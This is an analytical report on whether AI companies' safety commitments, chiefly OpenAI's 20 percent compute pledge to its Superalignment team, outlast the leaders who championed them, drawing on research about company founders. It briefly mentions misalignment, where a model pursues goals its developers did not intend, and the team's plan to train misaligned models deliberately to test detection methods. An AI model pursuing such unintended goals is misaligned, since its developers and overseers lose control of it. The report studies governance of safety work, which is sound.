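# Whether AI safety commitments survive the departure of the leaders who made them

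## Safety commitments, their champions and how survival is judged

Leading AI companies have promised to devote staff, computing power and special governance arrangements to safety. This report examines whether such promises survive after the leaders who made them leave. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within days of the team's two leaders leaving in May 2024, while Google DeepMind's alignment team grew after a merger in 2023.

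Both teams worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people overseeing them. When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it conceded that it had no way to control such a system (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Alignment work is expensive, competes with the company's next product for specialised chips and scarce researchers, and can produce findings that delay a release. Its success is also hard to demonstrate when budgets are set, because the result is an accident that never happens. The work therefore usually needs an advocate with standing inside the company, who may leave.

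### Commitments, champions and allocations

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI company to spend resources on safety, follow a safety rule or submit to a safety-minded authority. OpenAI made the first kind in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of its compute to safety. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips, that companies use to train, run and study AI models. A safety framework is a published set of rules that states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The best-known safety-minded authority is the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The trust elects part of Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company.

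The champion of a commitment is the founder, executive or team head who created it or defended it inside the company. A commitment can have several champions. In 2024 four people led the safety work at Google DeepMind and a co-founder, Shane Legg, acted as executive sponsor, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team's own account, so no single resignation would have removed every defender. Superalignment was more vulnerable, since Kahn's sources thought only one person on the team had the political capital to win arguments over compute.

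Safety allocation means the staff, money and compute that a company gives to safety work, regardless of what it has promised. It is hard to measure. When asked about the size of the DeepMind team, one member said that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary, and that this excluded colleagues working on the safety of present-day products. Growth can also mislead, because a team that grows by a third while the company doubles becomes a smaller share of it. A fully staffed team may also lack enough compute.

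### Five holders of a commitment

A company can base a safety commitment on a person's word, a team, a published policy, a governance right or a law. Each takes more formal effort to undo than the one before it, so the list runs from weakest to strongest on paper.

A person's word is a promise by a founder or executive, or a company slogan with nothing to enforce it. It can be undone when that person changes their mind or a successor never shared the conviction. Google displayed its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the motto had no legal force, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), and critics accuse the company of abandoning it.

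A team is harder to undo, because it has a head, a budget and members who want the work to continue, but an executive can still disband it with a memo. OpenAI created a mission alignment team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. It later disbanded the team by transferring all seven members elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported.

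Outsiders can compare a published policy with the company's conduct. But the company can rewrite the policy if it is willing to publish a new version and accept any embarrassment that follows. A rewrite does not always weaken the policy. Google DeepMind's team acknowledged in 2024 that the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework contained no commitments, and gave the early stage of the science as the reason. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by team members Shah and Farquhar (2026), describes later versions that spelled out the expected protections more clearly and added a section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

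A governance right is a share or board seat that carries power over the company. Removing it takes a vote under rules fixed in advance, and often the consent of the people who would lose the power. Most routes for amending Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust need the trustees' agreement, but a supermajority of stockholders can act without them, and the required supermajority grows over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Under the plan in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing its shares, the trust elects a majority of the board, while a single founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this as meaning that founders and employees together can overrule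 the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If that reading is right, the trust gains power as the founders leave, unlike a personal promise, which weakens when the person who made it leaves.

A law is the hardest kind of commitment to undo, since a legislature must repeal or amend it and the company can only lobby, but it may not constrain the company much. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements still leave it wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. A vague legal duty that no outsider can enforce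 may well constrain a company less than a team with a real budget does.

The ranking therefore measures only how hard a commitment is to formally repeal. A company can leave a charter or policy unchanged and still cut the staff who put it into practice.

### Three outcomes

A commitment is kept in substance when it still directs resources or decisions after its champion leaves. Suppose a company promises that its testing group may hold back any release for up to two weeks. The head of the group resigns, and eight months later the successor holds back a profitable model for nine days while engineers repair a fault. The promise has survived, even if the company has renamed the group.

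A commitment is kept in name when its title, document or body remains but no longer directs resources or decisions as it did. For example, a safety council might review models before release until its chair leaves. It might then keep its page on the company's website but meet twice a year to discuss models that customers have been using for months.

A commitment has lapsed if the company has withdrawn it, dissolved it or left it unfulfilled. For example, a company might promise to hire fifty safety engineers by the end of the year, but hire only ten and let the deadline pass without comment. Or it might hire all fifty, then move them to product work when its research chief leaves. The departure could have caused the lapse only in the second case.

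Real cases fit these categories less neatly, mostly because companies tend to disperse safety work instead of abolishing it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) shows that the two sides hardly differ on the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk. This could be a loss, because no single team has the whole picture any more, or a gain, because the analysis now sits next to the engineering. Similarly, Shah and Farquhar say that much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework used to happen inside their team and has since spread across a great many teams at the company, which they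 present as expansion. Which description fits depends on whether the dispersed staff have at least the time, chips and authority that the single team had, and an organisation chart doesn't show that.

The judgment also depends on when it is made. A commitment may still be in force six months after its champion leaves but gone after two years, so recent cases allow only provisional answers.

### Why departures are hard evidence to read

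A champion may lose influence months before leaving. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist and one of the two heads of Superalignment, voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, though he did not formally leave until May 2024, and Kahn's sources were clear that he played no part in directing the team in between. The useful comparison of the team's compute is therefore between the months before November 2023 and the months after. Comparing March with April 2024 would not show the effect of losing him, because he was already absent in both months.

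Other leaders' roles also changed before they formally left their posts. Joshua Achiam, who led mission alignment at OpenAI, lost the team in February 2026, became chief futurist and left on 24 July, according to Qin (2026), in *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*. Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 but stayed on as chairman. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change as formalising a shift away from daily management. The moment when an executive's requests begin to fail matters more to the fate of a commitment than the date of resignation, but it usually has no clear date.

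A commitment that is already failing can also give its champion a reason to resign, so that the failure causes the departure. Jan Leike, the other head of Superalignment, resigned on 14 May 2024, right after Sutskever's announcement (Fortune, 2024). Three days later, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the remark in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, on the day the news of the team's dissolution came out.

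Kahn's sources disagreed about the timing of the failure. Five said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after the boardroom fight of November 2023, which fits the idea that the loss of a champion did the damage. One said the trouble had been there from the start, when Sutskever still had full standing. Both accounts may be partly true, since an early shortage could have worsened later. But if the shortage began before Sutskever lost standing, a better succession plan would not have saved the pledge.

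Commercial change is another possible explanation when a safety team shrinks. The executives who left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, as it prepared to go public, included its heads of safety and ethics and its chief futurist, but also its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described the exits as a long-overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. The Next Web noted that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. Google DeepMind's change of leadership also came while its next flagship model was months behind schedule. A safety team that shrinks at such a time may have shrunk because its champion left, or because the company was cutting back on everything that does not bring in revenue.

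Finally, the cases outsiders know about are a biased sample. Reporters are more likely to cover a broken promise than a team that carries on with its work for years. Much of what outsiders know about the survival of DeepMind's team comes from its own members, who have an interest in describing it well. Some failures, however, stay hidden. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it; after the terms became public, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced them and was changing them, according to Kahn. The bias towards publicised failures is probably stronger than the bias from hidden ones, but nobody has measured it. A partial remedy is to list everything a company promised in a given year and track each promise, including the dull ones.

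### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be compute budgets from before and after a champion lost influence. OpenAI reassesses its compute allocations every quarter, and researchers can request extra "flex" capacity in between, so records of grants and refusals should exist. If a team's share of compute was falling while its champion still had full authority, the commitment was already failing. If the share held steady until the champion lost influence and then dropped, while other research teams kept theirs, the loss of the champion is the most likely cause. A drop across all research outside the main products would suggest that the cause was commercial change.

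Headcounts are easier to obtain but are weaker evidence. They need to cover the same kinds of staff each year and be compared with the company's total headcount.

The clearest evidence that a commitment to follow a rule or submit to an authority has outlasted its champion is a release that a safety body stopped or delayed after the champion left, to the company's disadvantage. OpenAI slowed its next model in early August 2026 because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company called critical. This came only days after the reported break-up of Preparedness, which suggests that some power to hold back models outlived the team in its old form. But OpenAI did not disclose who made the decision, as The Next Web pointed out, so it is hard to credit any particular arrangement. A long period with no blocked releases is even harder to interpret, because the safety body may have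 been powerless or the models may have given no cause for alarm.

### The main departures

The table lists changes of role as well as exits, because the two often happen months apart. It includes *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), about OpenAI's safety systems group, and two announcements about a trustee, the earlier from Anthropic (2026). Turnover is part of the trust's design, since the first five trustees took one-year terms and the trustees elect their own successors.

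| Date | Person and post | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | Stopped working at the company; announced formal exit on 14 May 2024 | Kahn; Fortune |
| 14 May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI | Resigned | Fortune |
| 2024 | Lilian Weng, head of safety systems, OpenAI | Johannes Heidecke took over the post | Stan |
| February 2026 | Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment, OpenAI | Became chief futurist; left on 24 July 2026 | Qin |
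| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, OpenAI | Departure became public as safety and research merged | Stan |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal, former leader of safety teams, OpenAI | Left | Axios |
| End of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, head of Preparedness, OpenAI | Moved to other work inside the company | The Next Web |
| 5 August 2026 | Demis Hassabis, chief executive, Google DeepMind | Became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent | Nolan |
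| August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, OpenAI | Departure became public | Axios |
| 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, trustee, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Joined the trust in January; later stepped down to work for Anthropic | Anthropic; Anthropic |

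## What research on company founders says about what lasts

AI companies are few, and the departures of their safety leaders are recent. Research on company founders covers many more firms over longer periods, so it can suggest what to expect when a leader leaves. These studies measured things like personnel policies, staff turnover, business failure and changes of industry. None measured safety work, so any conclusion about safety teams is an extrapolation.

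The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in a 1965 essay, *Social Structure and Organizations*, that organisations take on features of the period in which they begin and often keep them long afterwards. Researchers now call this imprinting. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined it in 2013 as a process with three parts: a short period in which an organisation is unusually open to influence, a mark that the influence leaves, and the persistence of that mark after circumstances change. The last part is the hardest to show, since an old practice may continue because it still works. A company that still recruits from the same university, for example, shows an imprint only if better candidates have appeared elsewhere and it goes on recruiting there out of habit.

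Founder imprinting is the finding that choices made at a company's founding continue to shape it long afterwards. In *Organizational Ghosts*, Bednar and Brown (2023) also count periods of organisational change as sensitive periods for imprinting, so a merger or major restructuring may give later leaders a chance to have a lasting influence.

### The Stanford study of young technology firms

The most detailed evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. James Baron and Michael Hannan founded the project in 1994, and it produced about ten papers (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2007). It followed Silicon Valley firms that made computer hardware and software, telecommunications equipment, semiconductors, or medical and biological technology. Firms had to have at least ten employees and, with a few exceptions, be no more than ten years old. The researchers approached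 376 firms in the first two years, and 173 took part (Baron, Hannan and Burton, *Labor Pains*, 2001).

*The Company They Keep* (Burton 2001) describes interviews, typically an hour long, in which researchers asked founders how the company and its founding team had come about, and then whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". The researchers asked the chief executive at the time a similar question about the present. The answers differed on why employees would stay, how the company would choose them, and how it would control their work. Answers on these three points could combine in 36 ways, but 88 of the 154 founders whose answers Burton could classify fell into just five of those combinations.

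The table sets out the five models. Its last column uses counts from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), which compared each founder's model with that of the chief executive at the time of the interviews.

| Model | Why employees stay | Basis for hiring | Control of work | Chief executive held the founder's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 6 of 13 firms |
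| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture | 25 of 49 |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 7 of 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 5 of 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct supervision | 3 of 5 |

Two researchers classified the transcripts independently and then compared results. When a founder did not clearly favor one answer, the researchers assigned the engineering model, the default for Silicon Valley, so that group probably includes some founders with no firm view. Founders were also recalling intentions from years earlier and may have adjusted their memories to fit what the company had become. Baron and colleagues could partly check this. The model the founder recalled predicted how many managers and administrators the firm now had, while the current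 chief executive's model did not. If founders had been adjusting their memories to fit the present, the current chief executive's answers should have been the better predictor.

In *The Road Taken*, a study of 100 of the firms, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) found that the founder's model shaped which personnel policies a firm adopted, when it adopted them and how soon it appointed its first full-time personnel manager. A founder's idea of why people come to work could thus end up in hiring rules and job descriptions that a successor would inherit.

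The project's findings about which models last conflict. Hannan, Burton and Baron (1996), in *Inertia and Change in the Early Years*, reported that the star and commitment models were less stable than the engineering model and a "factory" model from the earlier, four-part classification. Five years later Baron and colleagues, with more firms and the five-part classification, found that commitment and bureaucracy were the most persistent. The change of categories may explain some of the difference, but the numbers are also very small. Only 11 founders held the pure commitment model, so one firm more or less changes its survival rate by nine percentage points. These data are a poor basis for predicting whether a company built on devotion to a cause will keep its character longer than one built on interesting technical problems.

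### Costly to change, and often changed anyway

Hannan and colleagues tracked the firms until June 2001 to learn what happened to those that had abandoned the founder's employment model. They counted a firm as failed if it closed, vanished without trace, or was bought in what press and analysts' reports described as a failure. Twenty-eight of the 154 firms failed. Changing the model roughly tripled the rate of failure, whether or not the company had also hired a chief executive from outside. Hiring an outside chief executive while keeping the model had no detectable effect on the failure rate.

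Among the 42 firms that listed their shares after the interviews, those that changed their model without also bringing in an outside chief executive grew in market value about 5 percent a month more slowly than those that kept theirs. After three years at that rate, a firm that kept its model would be worth nearly six times as much as an otherwise identical one that changed. According to the paper's abstract, bringing in an outside chief executive also slowed growth, but the estimate for that change alone is about 1 percent a month and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

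Hannan and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that employees and investors can accept a new leader more easily than a new understanding of what the company is. One might conclude that a safety commitment is secure once it is part of that understanding.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, though, because only 18 firms had an outside chief and an unchanged model. For these firms, the published coefficients imply a 95 percent interval from about a sixth of the normal failure rate to nearly five times it, so a tripling is well within the range.

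Firms often abandoned the founder's model despite the harm this could do them. About half had moved away from it by the time of the interviews, when a typical firm was six years old. The true share may be higher, because firms that changed early and collapsed never entered the sample.

Baron and colleagues found that the model was unchanged in 64.3 percent of firms where a founder was still chief executive, but in only 23.6 percent of the others. Founders may have protected their models, or boards that wanted a different kind of company may have replaced the founders. Either way, the drawbacks of changing the model did not deter most successors.

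Changing the model may do less damage under a successor. The slowdown in market value was about 3 percent a month when a new outside chief accompanied the change, against 5 percent when one did not. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the people who made the original bargain break it, and that investors expect a newcomer to change things. The gap between the two estimates is small for a sample of 42 firms, but if they are right, a new chief can drop a predecessor's safety commitment with less damage than the predecessor would suffer.

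Money troubles could also have caused both the change of model and the failure. Hannan told Stanford GSB that companies often change how they manage employees to cut costs. The researchers controlled for revenue, but they found no figures for about a third of the monthly observations and entered zero for them. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much cash a start-up has left.

### The people who carry the imprint

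Baron and colleagues also found that staff turnover rose after a change of model. The extra departures seemed to come mostly from the longest-serving employees, which the researchers took as a sign that these employees were disenchanted. They could not date the changes of model, so they could not fully rule out that high turnover came first and prompted the changes. If their reading is right, resistance to a change may not last, because the employees most likely to object leave and their replacements never knew the old arrangement.

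Losing a founder significantly increases employee turnover at start-ups, according to *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a US Census Bureau working paper that studies founders' premature deaths. The effect is larger among employees who had worked alongside the founder for longer. It is also larger in older and bigger start-ups, which one might expect to depend less on their founders.

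Early employees matter as well as founders. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) again used premature deaths and found that losing someone who had joined in a start-up's first year reduced employment and revenue for at least ten years, while losing a later recruit had only a small, temporary effect. Some of what a company learned at its founding is evidently known only to particular people and never becomes part of its procedures.

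A post can continue to reflect the first person who held it. Beckman and Burton (2008), in *Founding the future*, traced top management teams from founding to stock market listing and found that the founding team's work experience and the first set of functional posts constrained how the team later developed. Research on single posts has tested a related idea, the position imprint, by comparing how long successors stay. Suppose a company's first head of finance was an engineer, although most companies give the job to an accountant. The findings imply that a later head of finance with an engineering background will tend to stay longer than one without. Successors who match both the first holder and the usual profile stay longest.

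How long someone holds a post is weak evidence of how much power they have. A head of safety who resembles the first one might stay for years in a post that no longer has a budget, and the company would then be keeping its commitment in name only.

### What happens when a founder goes

Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, found that start-ups became less likely to change after losing a founder, even though investors often replace founders in the hope of bringing about change. Because founders often leave for reasons connected with the company's prospects, they compared start-ups whose founders had died prematurely with similar ones whose founders had not. The decline in the likelihood of change was larger in recessions and smaller when the lost founder had more experience in the industry.

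The size of the effect is unsettled. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, a summary from one author's former school, uses data on 33,000 start-ups from 1990 to 2015 and reports that the chance of a major change fell by about 24 percent. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*, from the other author's school, reports a fall of about 50 percent.

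These results seem to contradict the Stanford project, where firms without a founder in charge had changed far more. The way founders left does not fully explain the difference, since Kim and Kim found less change after founder turnover in general, not only after deaths. A better explanation is that the studies measured different things. Kim and Kim counted moves to another industry or location, which require someone to persuade investors and staff and find the money. The Stanford project tracked employment models, which can shift through a series of hiring decisions that nobody announces. A start-up could lose its founder and stay in the same industry and location, yet drop much of what the founder cared about.

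Safety work could follow either pattern. Starting a safety programme that takes specialised chips away from products resembles a change of industry, because someone with authority has to push it through. Letting an existing programme shrink requires much less authority. Losing a champion may therefore do more harm to commitments that still have to be built up than to those already in operation.

Studies of performance also show the need to separate cause from correlation. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, by Ewens and Marx, found that start-ups that replaced their founders did worse than those that didn't, but troubled start-ups were also more likely to replace them. To isolate the effect of replacement, the paper used changes to non-compete laws in 14 states, which altered the supply of outside executives for reasons unrelated to any one start-up. On that evidence, replacement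 improved performance.

In *Survival beyond succession?*, Haveman and Khaire (2004) considered the earlier research inconclusive on whether succession helps or harms organizations, and expected the answer to depend partly on the founder's ideological zeal. Such zeal is probably closer to a safety champion's role than anything in the Stanford interviews.

### How a departed leader can keep influence

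Bednar and Brown studied two American book printers, Edwards Brothers and Malloy, as they merged. They spent 21 days and a night on site over eight months and interviewed 20 current employees from each company. They gave each interviewee a blank timeline and asked them to describe the defining moments and people in the company's history. Employees named 62 former colleagues at Edwards Brothers and 44 at Malloy, but only Marty Edwards and Herb Upton came up in every interview at their respective companies. Both were former chief executives, but neither had founded the company.

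Both leaders had served for a long time, were visible to the whole workforce, and were known for competence and for caring about employees. After they left, their influence persisted through association, through physical reminders such as portraits, and through practices that continued without them. At Malloy, staff used to collect money for a Christmas present for Upton. He refused it, so they began spending the money on improvements such as windows for the bindery, and his successor kept up the custom. Employees also imagined what the former leaders would think of a decision, and some used their memory of them to disparage other styles of management.

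In both companies the successor was the former chief's son, who had unusual reasons to honour his predecessor. Bednar and Brown recount two older cases that show how much the successor can matter. The death of a founder of Alcoholics Anonymous had little effect on its activities, because its structures and routines already embodied his values. At the National Council on Alcoholism, a successor "diluted and confused" the founder's influence, and conflict followed.

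The interviews recorded what employees remembered and felt, and no one measured whether those memories affected budgets. Fond memories of a safety leader might help staff argue for resources, but they might also lead them to believe the company is keeping a commitment it no longer funds.

### Chief executives and social spending

Spending on social responsibility resembles safety work more closely than an employment model does, because it also competes with products for money. *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2019) attributed a large share of the variation in companies' social responsibility scores to differences between individual chief executives. The scores are outside ratings of matters such as a company's environmental record and treatment of employees, so they reflect conduct as well as spending.

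These estimates come from statistical models that include a separate term for each chief executive, which is used to measure how much of the variation chief executives account for. If a company scores 40 under one chief executive and 60 under the next, the model attributes the 20-point rise to the new one unless another variable in the model explains it. But the board may have already decided to improve the company's record and picked a chief executive who would do so.

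Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) developed this criticism in *Managers with and without Style*. They compared how corporate policies such as investment and borrowing changed after departures that boards had not chosen, such as deaths, and after those that boards had probably brought about. Unusually large changes followed only the departures that boards had probably brought about. They did not study social spending, but the same doubt applies to it.

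Safety spending is likely to change after a board replaces the chief executive, whether the board or the new chief executive wanted it to, so the dispute hardly affects predictions about the budget. It matters much more for protecting the budget, because if the board wanted the cut, a rule that limits the chief executive's discretion will hold only if it also binds the board.

### Three expectations for AI companies

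The first expectation is that structures and hiring patterns will outlast budgets. The Stanford project found that founders' ideas persisted in later personnel policies, and Beckman and Burton found that the positions a company created early constrained its later management teams. Neither study compared these with budgets, so the ranking is an inference. A test would record when, after a champion's departure, the safety team lost staff or compute, when its reporting line moved, and when the company began hiring different kinds of people for it. The expectation would be wrong if companies regularly dissolved safety teams but kept giving safety work the same amount of compute.

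A position should also continue to reflect the background of the first person who held it. If a company's first head of safety was a research scientist, later heads with a similar background should stay longer than, say, lawyers or product managers. If several successors with backgrounds like the first head's each left quickly, that would be evidence against this.

The final expectation is that a new chief executive will change discretionary spending first, meaning spending they can change without amending a contract, a charter or a law. This expectation has the weakest support, since it rests on disputed estimates of executives' influence and on the fact that such spending is easiest to change. If it is right, a safety team's compute will change within the first few budget rounds, possibly upwards, while published policies and formal bodies stay the same. It would be wrong if the change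 began before the new chief executive arrived, or if legally protected resources changed just as quickly.

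## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of its compute, but the promise was hard to check because OpenAI did not state how much compute it had or when it would hand over the share. The team lasted ten months and, according to people who knew its work, never got close to 20 percent. Their accounts conflict on how far the loss of the team's most powerful advocate was to blame.

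### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), its announcement of 5 July. The opening paragraph introduced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, OpenAI said it would dedicate the compute "over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment in general, meaning the alignment of systems much smarter than people. It called the team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute. Someone who read only the opening would expect the team to get the compute, but the later wording allowed OpenAI to give it to anyone working on the problem.

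Both versions limited the pledge to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and to one kind of work. OpenAI described this new effort as an addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and reducing risks such as misuse, disinformation and overreliance.

Sutskever and Leike wrote the announcement. Sutskever had made the problem his main research focus, and Leike had led OpenAI's existing alignment team, most of which joined the new one. At the time, Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

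Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike planned to use the compute to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a vast scale. To get there, they would train models to help people judge the work of other models, search automatically for dangerous behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. They aimed to solve the core technical problem by July 2027.

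### Who decided what the team received

The pledge covered four years, but OpenAI budgeted compute quarterly. Nothing in Kahn's account suggests that the 20 percent was a standing entry in those budgets, so someone would have to argue for the team's share in each of the sixteen quarters.

Kahn's sources, six people familiar with the team's work, said that the team received far less than the promised share in the regular budget. It also asked for "flex" compute between budget rounds, but executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, so there is no account of the refusals from the people who made them.

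In 2026, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. This fits what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier.

In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a system smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The paper shows that the team could do research without anything like 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, but it is weak evidence of whether the larger plan was feasible, since that plan depended on scale.

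### What 20 percent could mean

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The pledge could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

The first two readings differ because "compute" can mean either a stock of chips or an amount of processing. If OpenAI sets aside a fifth of its chips for four years, the team gets a fifth of the original yearly capacity each year. If OpenAI instead spreads a fifth of one year's processing over four years, the team gets a twentieth of that yearly capacity each year.

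Neither amount grows with the company. Let C be OpenAI's yearly compute at the time of the pledge, and suppose, for illustration, that total compute triples each year. Compute over the four years is then C, 3C, 9C and 27C, a total of 40C. The table gives the promised compute as a percentage of each year's total. The third row shows the percentages if OpenAI provides 1 percent of C in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 percent in the fourth. The last row shows what OpenAI would have to provide if the promise had covered a fifth of all its future compute.

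| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of C every year | 20 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 5% of C every year | 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1% of C for three years, then 17% of C | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% of each year's total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

On the most generous of the three readings that Kahn's source described, safety work gets 0.8C over the four years. A fifth of all future compute would be ten times as much, or 8C. On the other two readings, safety work gets 0.2C, a fortieth of what someone might expect after hearing that OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its compute. Slower growth would narrow the gap but not close it. Even if compute only doubled each year, a yearly 0.2C would fall to 2.5 percent of that year's compute by the fourth year.

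The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it may include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had already contracted for all the compute of the first two years, which is 4C, then even a pledge of a fifth of a fixed amount of processing would come to 0.8C, as much as the first row of the table provides over four years.

The research plan gives some reason for putting most of the compute in the fourth year, even though doing so sounds like an excuse. The team would have needed the most compute after building its automated researcher, which it could hardly have done in the first year. But the team repeatedly asked for flex compute and didn't get it, so it evidently needed more than its budget provided.

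This reading is also the hardest to check. A company that plans to deliver in the fourth year cannot be in breach during the first, and OpenAI dissolved the team before the first year was over. If the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is right, OpenAI fell far short on the first reading and kept its promise on the third. The second is harder to judge. If OpenAI's compute was tripling smoothly, it would have had about 2.5 times its July 2023 capacity by May 2024, and 2 percent of that equals 5 percent of C. The team could therefore have been receiving its 5 percent, but only towards the end and only at the top of the New Yorker's range.

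Even the use of old hardware is compatible with the pledge's wording. OpenAI promised only a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and those chips become its oldest as it buys new ones.

Leike and Sutskever probably did not intend to promise so little. Leike said that 20 percent was not a small amount, which would make little sense if the pledge meant 1 percent for the next three years. But the sentence they published let the executives who controlled the budget give them very little without clearly breaking the pledge.

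### Leike's resignation and Sutskever's testimony

Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May 2024. In the passages Goldman and Kahn reported, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership had reached a breaking point. He thought the company carried an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity and was long overdue in taking the implications of its work seriously. He ended by asking his former colleagues to change the culture and telling them he was counting on them.

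Leike also wrote that over the previous few months the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, which made the research harder and harder to do. His complaint is credible because he had led the team throughout and was criticising his former employer under his own name, while Kahn's sources spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their shares. But he did not mention 20 percent in the passages that the two Fortune articles quote, and "sometimes" suggests that the shortage was intermittent.

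Sutskever left on friendlier terms, at least in public. In his farewell post, he said he was confident OpenAI would build advanced AI that was both safe and beneficial.

Sutskever spoke about the team again under oath in May 2026, as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, had sued the company and its leaders over its move towards profit, and lost, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. This confirms that he valued the work, though founders can be expected to praise their own teams. WIRED's report includes nothing from him about whether the team got its chips. His remark about the long term hints at why it may have had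 trouble getting them, since executives were dividing up compute every three months.

Other testimony concerned the attempt to remove Altman as chief executive. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever had been considering action against Altman for at least a year before the board's vote in November 2023, and had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". So he was already thinking about removing Altman when OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023.

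Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that Altman's dismissal had no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that she described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight. If the directors had acted because Altman was withholding compute from the team, the shortage would have caused the boardroom fight, rather than the reverse. Toner's account makes that less likely, so it is more reasonable to treat Sutskever's fall as a separate event and ask how it affected the team.

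### When the commitment failed

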